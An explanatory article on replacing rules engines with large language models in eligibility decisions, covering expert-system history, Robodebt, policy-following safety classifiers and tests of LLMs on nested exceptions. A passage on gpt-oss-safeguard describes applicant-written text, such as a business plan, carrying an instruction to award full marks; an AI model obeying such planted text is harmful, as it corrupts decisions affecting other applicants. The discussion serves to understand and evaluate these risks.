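# Replacing a symbolic rules engine with a large language model in a hybrid decision system

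## What a rules engine does and what changes when a language model takes its place

A rules engine is a program that applies explicit if-then rules to recorded facts and returns the conclusions that follow. Public agencies use rules engines to work out who gets a benefit, banks use them to screen loan applications, and insurers use them to accept or decline cover. The criteria are written as conditions that a person can read and change one at a time. The engine applies each condition exactly as written, even if it is badly written.

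A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text, one small piece at a time, after training on a very large body of writing. It accepts ordinary prose, so an organisation can give it the criteria and the case in plain language and take the decision from its output. The rules engine is usually one part of a hybrid decision system, in which different kinds of component carry out different steps. A clerk or a program first turns the application into facts (extraction). The engine draws conclusions from those facts (reasoning). Other software then sends the letter or pays the money (action). Replacing the engine with an LLM changes only the reasoning step.

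### Facts and rules

A small grant scheme for new businesses illustrates the middle step. The scheme requires 24 months of trading (A), unless the founder is under 30 (B). A request for more than 50,000 cancels the exception for young founders (C), and a national award overrides everything before it (D). Rules like these, in which one exception can cancel another, form an exception chain. Assessors then score each eligible applicant from 0 to 10 on need, business plan and local benefit, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The scheme funds anyone whose weighted total is 6.0 or more.

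For the engine, an applicant is a short list of typed facts: months trading, 12; founder's age, 27; award held, yes. Anything in the application that has no field does not exist for the engine. The scheme itself becomes eight rules:

- G1: the applicant is eligible if they hold a national award.
- G2: the applicant is eligible if they have traded for at least 24 months.
- G3: the applicant is eligible if the founder is under 30 and the age exception has not lapsed.
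- G4: the age exception lapses if the founder is under 30 and the request exceeds 50,000.
- G5: an eligible applicant's total is 0.5 × need + 0.3 × plan + 0.2 × local benefit.
- G6: the result is a grant if the total is at least 6.0.
- G7: the result is no grant if the total is below 6.0.
- G8: the result is no grant if the applicant is not eligible.

An applicant is eligible when D or A or (B and not C) holds. These four yes-or-no conditions give sixteen possible combinations, and only three make an applicant ineligible. In all three, the applicant has no award and too little trading.

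The word "not" in G3 and G8 needs care. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) deals with the same construction in a statute. Section 11(1) of the act gives citizenship to certain people, subject to section 11(2), which withholds it from some of them unless a further condition holds. The paper adds a condition to the main rule, that 11(2) does not prevent the acquisition, and uses a separate rule to define when 11(2) does prevent it. This "not" is negation as failure, which holds when every way of showing the opposite has failed. It is safe only under the closed world assumption, that anything the system cannot show to be true is false. In the grant scheme, an empty award field therefore counts as "no award". If extraction misses the award, the engine will refuse the applicant with no sign of an error.

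### Chaining and conflict resolution

An engine can run its rules forward or backward. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's (1984) *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, a book about Stanford University's medical program MYCIN, illustrates both directions with the rules "if P then Q" and "if Q then R". Forward chaining starts from the fact P and derives Q, then R. Backward chaining starts from the question of whether R holds and looks for a rule that concludes R. That rule depends on Q, and Q depends on P, so the engine looks up P or asks the user for it.

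Both directions reach the same conclusion but need different facts. If the goal is eligibility and the applicant has an award, backward chaining tries G1, finds the award and stops without needing the founder's age. Needing fewer facts suits a consultation in which a person types in the answers, and MYCIN worked mainly by backward chaining. In the outline in UT Austin's *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, the program counts a goal as true if it is already in the database. If it isn't, but some rule concludes it, the program turns to that rule's conditions. Otherwise, the program asks the user.

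A forward-chaining engine has to select which rule to apply next. *Rete* (Forgy, 1982) describes the cycle for OPS5, a programming language for rule systems. The engine keeps the current facts in a working memory. It finds every rule whose conditions the facts satisfy (match), selects one of them (conflict resolution), carries out that rule's actions, which usually alter the working memory (act), and starts again. It halts when no rule is satisfied.

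For example, an applicant might have 12 months of trading, a founder aged 27, a request for 60,000 and a national award. This applicant satisfies three eligibility rules, G1, G3 and G4, on the first cycle. G3 is satisfied because the engine has not yet derived that the age exception has lapsed. If G3 fires first, the engine records the applicant as eligible on grounds of age, which the scheme does not allow. The award makes this applicant eligible anyway, so only the recorded ground is wrong, but without the award the decision would be wrong too.

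The OPS languages had a remedy, which McDermott, in *The Formative Years*, calls the special case strategy. When one rule matches all the facts that another matches and more, the engine fires the more specific rule first. G4 matches the age and the request, while G3 matches only the age, so G4 fires first. The exception then lapses, and G3 can no longer fire. The order of G1 and G4 does not matter, and McDermott found that many such choices in his own program did not matter either. He also grouped his rules by subtask. The grant scheme needs the same grouping, with G1 to G4 finishing before G5 to G8 begin. Otherwise, G8 could refuse an applicant before the engine had worked out their eligibility.

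Matching is the slowest part of the cycle. Forgy noted that some systems spent more than nine-tenths of their running time on it, and his Rete algorithm reduces that time in two ways. It compiles the conditions of all the rules into one network of small tests, so that two rules with the same test share a single node, and it stores partial matches in the network between cycles, so that the engine only has to process changes. If a clerk corrects the request from 60,000 to 50,000, the engine sends a "minus" token for the old record and a "plus" token for the new one through the network. G4 and G3 change status, and the other stored matches stay the same. Rete makes an engine faster without changing its conclusions. Forgy's article is still at the top of *Papers*, Apache KIE's reading list for the current open-source engine Drools.

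### Decision tables and scorecards

Many engines also accept rules laid out as a decision table, with a column for each condition and a row for each rule. The eligibility half of the grant scheme fits in four rows, where a dash means that any value will do:

| Row | Award held | Months trading | Founder's age | Request | Eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | – | – | – | yes |
| 2 | – | 24 or more | – | – | yes |
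| 3 | – | – | under 30 | 50,000 or less | yes |
| 4 | – | – | – | – | no |

An award holder with 30 months of trading matches rows 1, 2 and 4, which do not all give the same output. Decision tables resolve such conflicts with a "hit policy". Oracle's *Configure a Hit Policy* lists four policies in the DMN standard for decision tables that return a single row's output. "Unique" allows only one row to match, "any" allows several if their outputs are the same, "first" takes the topmost match, and "priority" takes the highest-ranked output. The table above works under "first", and also under "priority" if the designer ranks "yes" above "no". According to Camunda's *DMN Hit Policy*, the default is "unique", which would require the designer to add conditions until no two rows overlap. Red Hat, in its notes on building these policies into Drools, calls "first" tables poor practice because they give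 no clear overview of the decision logic, and adds that their meaning depends on the order of the rows. In *First (and priority) hit policy are unpredictable with partial input*, Wijngaard reported to the body that maintains the standard that a lower row can produce an output before a higher one can, while some inputs are still missing. An online form that ran the grant table before the applicant had reached the question about awards would show "not eligible" and then change its answer.

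A decision table is easy to check, but Sergot and colleagues point out that tables and decision trees suit a class of problems fixed in advance, whereas rules in logical form also let a program derive other consequences.

The second half of the scheme, G5 to G7, is a weighted scorecard, so strengths can make up for weaknesses. One extra point on need adds 0.5 to the total, as much as two and a half points on local benefit. The eligibility rules don't allow this kind of trade-off, so even the highest need score can't make up for a missing month of trading.

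### One applicant and the derivation trace

The applicant with the award scores 7 on need, 5 on plan and 4 on local benefit. The total is 3.5 + 1.5 + 0.8 = 5.8, which is below 6.0, so the applicant is eligible and gets no grant. Along with the result the engine can print a derivation trace, the list of facts and rules from which it derived the conclusion:

| Step | Conclusion | Rule | Derived from |
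|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the age exception lapses | G4 | age 27; request 60,000 |
| 2 | the applicant is eligible | G1 | national award held |
| 3 | the total is 5.8 | G5 | step 2; scores 7, 5 and 4 |
| 4 | no grant | G7 | step 3; 5.8 is below 6.0 |

A fuller trace also lists the rules that failed: G2 because 12 is less than 24, G3 because of step 1, G6 because of step 3, and G8 because of step 2. The applicant can see that neither the short trading record nor the size of the request did any harm, and that one more point on any of the three scores would have brought the grant. (A point on local benefit would have been just enough, at exactly 6.0.)

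MYCIN kept a record of this kind, called a "history tree", which Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Each node held a goal, the rules the program tried for it, whether each rule succeeded, and why any failed. A physician could type WHY to see which rule needed the fact MYCIN was requesting, or HOW to see what had established an earlier conclusion. Sometimes the tree traced a fact only to the user's own input. In one session the physician typed HOW about a gram stain, a laboratory test on bacteria, and the program printed "You said so", with the number of the question.

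Every derivation trace ends in facts that came from outside the rules engine. The grant trace proves that a score of 4 on local benefit led to the result of 5.8, but it cannot show why the assessor gave a 4.

### From MYCIN to the British Nationality Act

Work on MYCIN, a system built to advise physicians on drugs for bacterial infections, began in 1972. A typical rule used an organism's staining and shape to conclude that there was "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" for a particular identity. The number is a degree of certainty, which an eligibility rule doesn't have. A more lasting feature of the Stanford group's design was that it kept the medical rules in a knowledge base, separate from the inference engine that applied them. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, this separation let the experts state a rule at one meeting and quickly see its consequences in a working prototype.

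Industry took up the method to process computer orders. Digital Equipment Corporation let customers combine hundreds of components, and many orders arrived with parts missing. At Carnegie Mellon University, John McDermott wrote R1, a program in the OPS languages that completed and arranged these orders. Digital called it XCON. McDermott (1980), in *R1*, reported 772 rules and an average of 1,056 rule firings for an order of about 90 components. In a trial on 50 real orders, six experts found 12 mistakes in the program's knowledge, and after corrections it configured all of the orders properly. Digital used it regularly from January 1980. Polit, writing from inside the company in *R1 And Beyond*, later counted 2,500 rules. Soloway et al. (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, counted 6,200, about half of which changed every year.

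The program closest to a modern benefits system is the one for the British Nationality Act 1981. Over two months in the summer of 1983, Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the act's 73 pages into rules in the logic programming language Prolog, without expert legal help. By December, a part of the program with about 150 rules was running on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. Sergot and colleagues estimated that the complete act would take about 500 rules. In their sample dialogue, a user asks whether Peter, born in May 1983, was a citizen the following January. The program asks for his place of birth and details about his father, then confirms that he was a citizen under section 1(1). If the user enters the command "how", the program lists the rule and conditions that the answer rests on. Where the act uses a vague phrase such as "good character", the program assumes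 that the condition is met and includes it in the answer, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character.

The hardest passage concerned babies found abandoned. The act presumes that such a child was born in the United Kingdom to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". The obvious translation contains two negatives, and treating both as negation as failure reverses what Parliament meant. When nobody knows who the parents are, the program cannot show that they qualify, so it concludes that they do not and denies the child citizenship. The researchers noticed this and rewrote the rule so that someone has to supply the contrary evidence as a fact. If they had missed it, the program would have contained a specification error, which is a rule that somebody wrote down wrongly and the engine then applies exactly as written, in this case to every foundling.

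### The language model in the engine's place

An LLM instead processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the sequence and repeats the computation. The system generates a grant decision the same way it generates any other sentence. If, after the words "The decision is", the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the token that begins a refusal and 0.1 to the token that begins an award, a weighted random draw will produce an award in about one run out of ten.

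In what follows, an LLM-only design is one in which the criteria are written in the prompt, the text that the LLM receives, and the LLM itself returns the decision. For the grant scheme the exchange of components looks like this:

| Step | Input and output | With a rules engine | LLM-only design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | application in, facts out | clerk or form software | unchanged |
| Reasoning | facts and criteria in, decision out | **rules engine** | **LLM** |
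| Action | decision in, letter or payment out | payment and mailing software | unchanged |

The prompt might contain the scheme's two paragraphs of rules, the applicant's record and an instruction to answer "grant" or "no grant". No one has to write G1 to G8, and a phrase like "good character" can stay as it is. The system also no longer applies separate rules. The model processes the criteria and the case together, using numerical parameters fixed in training, and no mechanism guarantees that the cap of 50,000 takes effect before the age exception or that the award outranks both. The model's scores may also replace the assessors' if the organisation has it read and grade the business plan. A criterion score is the number the LLM gives a case on one criterion. Unlike the assessor's 4, it comes from the same component that adds up the total.

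Many LLMs write out reasoning before they answer. This changes the computation, because each token becomes part of the input for later tokens. Once the model has written a total of 5.8, for example, "no grant" becomes a more likely continuation. The written reasoning can look much like an engine's derivation trace, but the trace records the rules that fired, while the reasoning is more text from the same process that produces the verdict. Researchers call a stated reason, score or weight faithful if it matches what actually produced the decision. An LLM's stated reasons, scores and weights can't be assumed to be faithful without evidence.

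A test that compares only verdicts can miss mistakes in how a model applies the rules, as the applicant with the award shows. A model might stop at the 12 months of trading and refuse, or follow the chain as far as the 60,000 and overlook the award. Either way it returns "no grant", as the engine does, so the test marks it correct. If the score for need rises from 7 to 8, the total becomes 6.3 and the engine awards the grant, but a model that makes either mistake still refuses.

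## Why organisations want to replace rules: vague terms, unforeseen cases and upkeep

A programmer could write the grant scheme's eight rules in an afternoon, but benefit law and insurance guidelines can run to hundreds or thousands of rules, and they keep changing. The organisation already has its criteria in prose, so the rules are a second copy in a formal language. Someone has to write and check that copy, then correct it whenever the prose changes. An LLM works from the prose. It also accepts words that rule writers struggle with, such as "reasonable" or "viable", and facts for which the form has no field. Supporters of replacement therefore expect to save labour and handle awkward cases more sensibly, and they can cite considerable evidence from the history of rules engines.

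### Writing the rules and keeping them current

Most specialists can decide a case more easily than they can list the conditions they used. A second person who knows the rule language therefore has to question the specialist, turn the answers into rules, test them on examples and come back with the mistakes. Builders of expert systems such as MYCIN and XCON call this difficulty the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Polit noted that as the questioning improves the builders' understanding of the problem, they may have to redefine the task or change the design.

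Work on XCON continued at Digital long after delivery. The company gave it to a group made up mostly of its own engineers, none of whom knew the language it was written in. They needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain it themselves. Digital then set up a training programme, with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. XSEL, a companion program for sales staff, needed its own maintainers because the XCON group had no time to spare. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

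If about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, its maintainers were altering roughly 60 rules a week. Wright (1993) called the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid the most serious drawback to emerge after deployment. Soloway et al. described the program's performance as satisfactory but found it increasingly hard to change, and Digital designed a new rule language, RIME, for writing XCON's successor. In a collection of thousands, a new rule can interact with rules that its writer has never read. Even in the small grant scheme, anyone who edits G3 has to remember that G4 must fire first.

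An LLM would remove only part of this burden. XCON's rules changed because Digital's products changed, and someone would have to describe each new component to an LLM too. They would no longer have to translate the description into rules, but they would still have to check that each edit to the description changed the right decisions and no others. XCON is an extreme case, and a scheme whose criteria change once a year has much less to gain.

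### Words that no list of conditions exhausts

Some criteria are hard to translate into rules however much work an organisation puts in. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that this is because general words have an "open texture", meaning that they apply clearly to some cases and uncertainly to others. Better drafting cannot remove all the uncertainty, he argued. His example was a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether the rule covers a toy car with an electric motor.

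Hart gave two reasons why more careful drafting couldn't have prevented the problem. Nobody can foresee every combination of facts, and people have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. Whoever wrote the park rule wanted peace and quiet but had never weighed that against a child's pleasure in a toy car, so somebody has to make that choice when the case arises. Lawmakers sometimes leave such choices open on purpose by setting a general standard, such as a "fair rate" or "reasonable care", and letting officials or courts work out what it requires.

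In the grant scheme, assessors apply a standard of this kind when they score whether a business plan is viable. A programmer might try the condition "projected income exceeds projected costs by month 18". A bakery with invented sales figures would pass, while a firm with a signed three-year contract and heavy early costs would fail. Adding "the projections are realistic" repairs the rule, but someone also has to interpret "realistic".

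The engine therefore needs a person or another component to judge the plan first. G5 can't compute a total without a plan score, and G6 and G7 can't fire without a total. Without the score, the engine can still refuse ineligible applicants under G8, but it can't decide any eligible applicant's case. The judgement can also settle the outcome, since the award holder would have got the grant with a plan score of 6 instead of 5. That 5 remains open to dispute even though the engine's arithmetic is exact.

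A rules engine can also mishandle cases that nobody foresaw when the rules were written. Suppose two founders, aged 26 and 41, apply together with 12 months of trading, no award and a request for 30,000. The form has one field for the founder's age. The applicants are eligible under G3 if the clerk enters 26, but not if the clerk enters 41. Either way, the engine prints a derivation trace with no sign that the scheme never dealt with joint founders. An LLM given the whole application receives both ages, and its output may point out the gap or take account of the purpose of the age exception.

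This is the best argument for an LLM, though Hart's analysis also limits it. A borderline case has no settled answer for the model to retrieve, so its output amounts to a new choice about what the scheme should reward, one that nobody in the organisation has made. Human assessors make such choices too, but their manager can ask them to agree on a policy for joint founders and write it down.

### Robodebt: a wrong rule applied exactly

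A rules engine's main attraction is that it applies the rule as written to every case. This doesn't help if the rule is wrong, as in Australia's well-documented Robodebt scheme. From 2015 to 2019 the government used automated data-matching and calculation to reclaim welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. A royal commission later investigated the scheme, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview of how it worked.

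The Department of Human Services compared the income each recipient had declared with the income employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed, the recipient had to explain the difference online. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain it or confirmed the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which was often a whole financial year. It then recalculated the benefit from the averaged income and treated any excess payment as a debt. The Social Security Act 1991, however, based entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

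This simplified example of the effect uses invented benefit rates. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and then receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other 13. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $300. She has no income while she is on benefit, so every payment is correct and she owes nothing. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. At that income, her benefit would be 500 − 0.5 × 700 = $150, so the system finds an overpayment of $350 in each of the 13 fortnights and calculates a debt of $4,550. The scheme could add a penalty of 10 per cent.

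This error was especially likely to affect students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, as an expert who reported to the commission explained in the tax policy publication Austaxpolicy.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and asked employers for details where necessary. The new scheme began with 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, which would have taken more than 43 years to review at the old pace. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week. Its pilots had already shown that only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so it could have expected to use averaging in most cases. By 27 January 2017 the system had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online process. Many of them could not disprove the debt,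 because the department was asking about earnings from up to five years earlier and its website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

The online system also had software faults that sometimes deleted income people had declared and counted some earnings twice when employers' names did not match. Fixing those faults would not have saved the scheme, because averaging was itself an error in the specification. In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change.

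Readable rules prevented none of this. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme's business rules and reported in April 2017 that they accurately captured the legal requirements. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence, and in November the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone. It later refunded $746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. In June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a further $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants. By then the scheme had cost the government more than $2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

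This history gives supporters of replacement a fair argument. The department stopped looking at individual files because people could not read 866,857 of them. An LLM could read every payslip and letter in that many files, and might well have found that the woman in the example had stopped work in the middle of the year. But the department also chose to treat the employer's figure as sufficient to save money. An LLM told to average the income would have produced many of the same debts, and any departures from that instruction would have been unpredictable.

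Because an explicit rule had produced the debts, officials could find every debt that rested wholly or partly on its calculation and cancel them together once the government admitted the mistake. If an LLM's decisions had a mistaken tendency, officials could not find the affected decisions by searching for a rule number. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make the business rules and algorithms of automated decisions available for independent expert scrutiny. An agency that used only an LLM could publish its prompt, and experts could check whether the criteria in it were lawful, but they could not tell from the prompt how the model would apply them.

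### A model built to apply a written policy

Online platforms already use LLMs to apply written policies in content moderation. A platform has rules about harassment, fraud or self-harm and must label each message as allowed or not. The usual tool is a classifier, a program that learns the distinction from thousands of labelled examples. When the policy changes, the platform has to label new examples and retrain the classifier.

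In October 2025 OpenAI released two models that work from the policy text instead. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the models interpret the developer's policy each time they make a decision. They take the policy and the text to classify as input, and return a label with their written reasoning. A developer can therefore change the policy by editing a document, much as an engine's owner edits a rule. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a policy as the developer's own categories, definitions and thresholds. The models come in two sizes, labelled 120b and 20b, and anyone can download them and run them on their own machines.

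The main test is in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), a technical report on the two models. The testers gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels under every policy.

| Model | Correct under every policy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal version) | 52.2% |
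| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking (a general model) | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b (before the extra training) | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b (before the extra training) | 32.1% |

A model that scores 46.3% may still get most single decisions right. With five policies and independent errors, for example, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would be right on all five only 47% of the time. The strict measure is still relevant to benefits and loans, where one misjudged condition can reverse the result. The comparison within the table is easier to interpret, and it shows that training specifically to reason from policies raised the larger model's score by almost 14 points. On two older moderation tests, the differences were small. The larger safeguard model scored 82.9% and 79.3% on F1, a measure that is high only if a model catches most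 violations and raises few false alarms, while gpt-5-thinking scored 79.8% and 81.0%. All these figures are more than a year old, so they are a poor guide to how current models would score.

OpenAI admits that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform its safeguard models, and suggests training one for more complex risks. It also admits that the safeguard models are slow and expensive to run on all of a platform's content. OpenAI itself first uses smaller, faster classifiers to select content for its Safety Reasoner, and in some cases the Safety Reasoner's check finishes in the background.

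Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI warns that the written reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was given. A reader who treats that reasoning as a derivation trace could misunderstand the policy. OpenAI also tested the models in ordinary chat, a use it does not recommend, with messages designed to make them break an instruction. On one such test the larger safeguard model scored 0.73 out of 1 and the smaller one 0.51, each lower than the model it came from. The result does not carry over directly to classification, but it is relevant to using an LLM to decide applications, because the applicant writes part of the input. A business plan could contain a sentence telling the model to award full marks, whereas an applicant cannot insert such an instruction into a rules engine that receives only an age and an amount.

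### Benefits and insurance in 2026

A change in US law has given agencies an urgent reason to consider AI. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, now requires many adults to do qualifying work or show that they are exempt, and states must check eligibility at least twice a year. The 44 affected state programmes must re-examine millions of people by January 2027. Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout—If Deployed Carefully* (2026) reports that six agencies have committed to using AI tools and another 21 are considering it.

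The term "AI tools" covers very different jobs. The article summarises advice from Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, and Himaja Nagireddy, a doctoral student, who would assign work by difficulty. They think LLMs are good at extracting facts from untidy documents, such as a scanned payslip or a doctor's handwritten notes, while flagging uncertain cases for a person. Predefined rules can then combine the extracted facts. They also think AI could approve straightforward cases automatically, leaving staff more time for complicated ones.

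Mello and Nagireddy are more cautious about "medical frailty", one of the grounds for exemption, because they regard subjective judgements as riskier to hand to AI. Frailty depends on whether a person has a "serious or complex" condition, or another health problem, that would "significantly impair" their work. These are open-textured terms, the kind for which an LLM looks most useful. If an LLM misreads a payslip, someone can find the mistake by checking the payslip. But two competent doctors might disagree about frailty after reading the same file, so it is hard to say which of the model's answers are wrong.

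Predictive tools, which estimate whether a person is eligible, require a state to choose which errors it would rather make. If it sets the tool to avoid removing eligible people, it will keep more ineligible people and risk action under federal fraud rules. If it chooses the opposite setting, eligible people will lose coverage. An exact condition, such as a minimum number of hours, does not require this choice once the hours are known.

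Staying with existing suppliers is also risky. Thirty states plan to do so, citing a lack of time, untested products and cost. Sixteen of them use a company whose earlier Medicaid eligibility algorithms had enough errors to prompt complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

Insurers are moving in the same direction. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organisation KFF, describes the use of AI to review claims as growing. This does not establish that LLMs are deciding the claims, since "AI" also covers statistical prediction and software that only sorts documents.

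### What vague terms justify

Defenders of rules engines can accept nearly everything so far and still conclude that vague terms justify using an LLM only for those terms, not for the whole decision. Three of the grant engine's seven inputs, the scores for need, plan and local benefit, call for judgement. The other four (the award, the months of trading, the founder's age and the amount requested) do not, and neither does the weighted sum. An LLM could supply the three scores while G1 to G8 stayed as they were. The cap of 50,000 would then always cancel the age exception, and an applicant who disputed the result could see which score to challenge. The program for the British Nationality Act allowed for such an arrangement by returning answers conditional on "good character", which someone else had to decide.

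Hart's argument makes precise and vague conditions harder to separate than this suggests, because even precise-looking ones have uncertain edges. "Months of trading" might start at registration, at the first sale or at the first invoice. Whoever fills in the field decides, and the engine receives only the number 12. But most applicants are well below or well above 24 months on any definition, and the organisation can write a definition to settle the rest, which nobody can do for "viable".

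Giving an LLM only the vague terms, such as "reasonable", would also leave an organisation with most of its upkeep if its exact rules change often. XCON's rules specified exactly which components worked together and where they went in a cabinet, and half of them changed every year. An organisation in that position might replace its exact rules as well to cut costs, but this would be justified only if the model applied them almost as reliably as the engine did. The grant scheme has only eight rules, which rarely change, so it would save very little by risking less reliable decisions.

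## How accurately a language model applies rules with nested exceptions

An organisation that wants an LLM to apply its exact rules as well as its vague ones needs to know how often the model misapplies nested exceptions. That error rate changed quickly during 2026. A model that refused certain eligible applicants every time in March approved most of them in April. By the autumn, the errors researchers still found mostly involved small models, very long chains of rules, and facts scattered over many files.

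### The formula for an exception chain

The grant scheme requires 24 months of trading (A) unless an exception is in force. As an implication, the rule is "if no exception is in force, then A". An implication is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false, so "if P then Q" means the same as "not P, or Q". The rule therefore becomes "an exception is in force, or A". The exception for young founders is in force when the founder is under 30 (B) and the request is not above 50,000 (not C). The exception for a national award (D) needs nothing else. Joining the pieces gives:

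(B and not C) or D or A

*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) derives the same formula for chains of this shape. In the formula, C cancels only the condition that shares its brackets. If a programmer instead wrote ((B or D) and not C) or A, a large request would cancel the award too.

The applicant with the award has 12 months of trading, a founder aged 27 and a request for 60,000, so A is false and B, C and D are true. The formula becomes (true and false) or true or false, which is true, so the applicant is eligible. Without the award, the formula would be false and the applicant would be ineligible. If the applicant still had no award but cut the request to 50,000, C would become false, the part in brackets would become true, and the applicant would be eligible again.

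Unlike G3 and G4, this formula has no firing order to get wrong, and a program can evaluate it exactly. Simpson and colleagues describe the probability that an LLM assigns to "eligible" as an approximation to a function that is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Training can make the approximation very good, but testing is the only way to find where it fails.

A model can be right most of the time while following the wrong formula. The table lists four shortcuts and how many of the sixteen combinations of A, B, C and D each one gets wrong.

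| Shortcut | Equivalent formula | Wrong out of 16 | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only at trading time | A | 5 | refuses eligible applicants |
| Overlooks the award | (B and not C) or A | 3 | refuses eligible applicants |
| Lets a large request cancel the award | ((B or D) and not C) or A | 2 | refuses eligible applicants |
| Overlooks the 50,000 cap | B or D or A | 1 | approves ineligible applicants |

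On a test that used each of the sixteen combinations equally often, a model that overlooked the award would score 81%. Among real applicants it would probably score much higher, because national awards are rare. If 8 applicants in 1,000 qualified only through an award, the model would be right 99.2% of the time but would wrongly refuse all eight. A useful test of exception chains therefore needs a much larger share of unusual cases than an organisation normally sees.

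### Exemption anchoring and exception chain collapse

Simpson and colleagues name two error patterns. In exemption anchoring, the model decides the case solely on the applicant's failure to meet the main requirement, even though another route is open. In exception chain collapse, the model takes the exceptions into account but combines them wrongly, for example by overlooking the award.

These names describe the models' answers, and the researchers did not examine the computation inside the models. Both mistakes lead to a refusal for the applicant with the award, so a tester needs a different case to tell them apart, such as a founder aged 27 with 12 months of trading, no award and a request for 30,000. A model that anchors on the trading record refuses this founder, while a model that only overlooks awards approves the request.

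### The 225 cases and the March results

The study comes from Aethis, a company that develops a rules engine for eligibility decisions. Its engine turns written rules into constraints for an SMT solver, a program that checks logical and arithmetic conditions exactly. The researchers compared it with LLMs on 225 cases in four domains:

| Domain | Source of the rules | Cases | Facts per case | Structure |
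|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life in the UK requirement | real UK law and guidance | 56 | 4 | alternative routes |
| English language requirement | real UK guidance | 43 | 12 | alternative routes with conditions |
| Spacecraft crew certification | invented statute | 68 | 11 | three-level exception chain |
| Construction insurance | invented wording, modelled on London market clauses | 58 | 14 | five-level exception chain |

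Each LLM received the full text of the rules, the facts as labelled values, and a general instruction to assess eligibility. It answered each case three times, and the researchers used the majority answer. They did not test every model on every domain.

Every model tested got all 56 of the Life in the UK cases right, and the leading models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also got all 43 of the English language cases right. Both immigration requirements offer several ways to qualify, but no exception cancels another. Model size still mattered, as GPT-5-nano, the cheapest model, got only 21 of the 43 English language cases right.

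The spacecraft statute has the same structure as the grant scheme. A pilot needs 500 flight hours and a licence (A), unless they are 60 or older (B). An orbital mission cancels the age exemption (C), and 1,000 flight hours override all the other conditions (D). In March 2026, GPT-5.4 got all 68 cases right, Sonnet 4.6 got 62, Opus 4.6 got 61 and GPT-5-mini got 51.

All the errors in the March baseline were false refusals. Most models failed the case of a 59-year-old pilot with 1,000 hours and no licence, who qualifies through the veterans' override. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 refused this pilot on all three runs, GPT-5-mini on two, and GPT-5.4 on none. Simpson and colleagues think the models treated the override as if it depended on age, like the exemption for over-60s.

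In another case, which fits neither pattern as neatly, a 60-year-old with a licence and 999 hours applied for an orbital mission. The mission cancels the age exemption, but this pilot doesn't need it because a licence and 999 hours meet the basic requirement. Opus 4.6 wrongly refused the application on every run. The equivalent mistake in the grant scheme would be to refuse a 27-year-old founder with 30 months of trading because their request for 60,000 cancelled an exception they didn't need.

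### Repeated runs and a targeted prompt

To check whether the seven cases that Opus 4.6 had failed were bad luck, the researchers then ran each one ten times at a temperature of 0.3, which allows some randomness in the choice of tokens. None of the 70 answers was correct. If the model had a 5% chance of success on each attempt, 70 straight failures would happen less than 3% of the time, and the researchers put the upper limit on the success rate at 4.19%. That limit pools all seven cases, and for any single case, ten failures are still compatible with a success rate as high as about 26%. At either rate, taking a majority vote would not have corrected the decisions for these applicants.

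The researchers tried to reduce errors with a prompt that warned about exception chains and told the model to evaluate each exemption independently. False refusals by Opus 4.6 fell from seven to four, but approvals of ineligible applicants rose from zero to 20, and its score dropped from 61 to 44 out of 68. The model approved pilots with 499 hours when the statute required 500, pilots with expired medical certificates, and pilots on orbital missions whose age exemption no longer applied. GPT-5.4's score fell from 68 to 67 with the same prompt. A second run with Opus 4.6 again produced 20 false approvals and four false refusals, though not on exactly the same cases.

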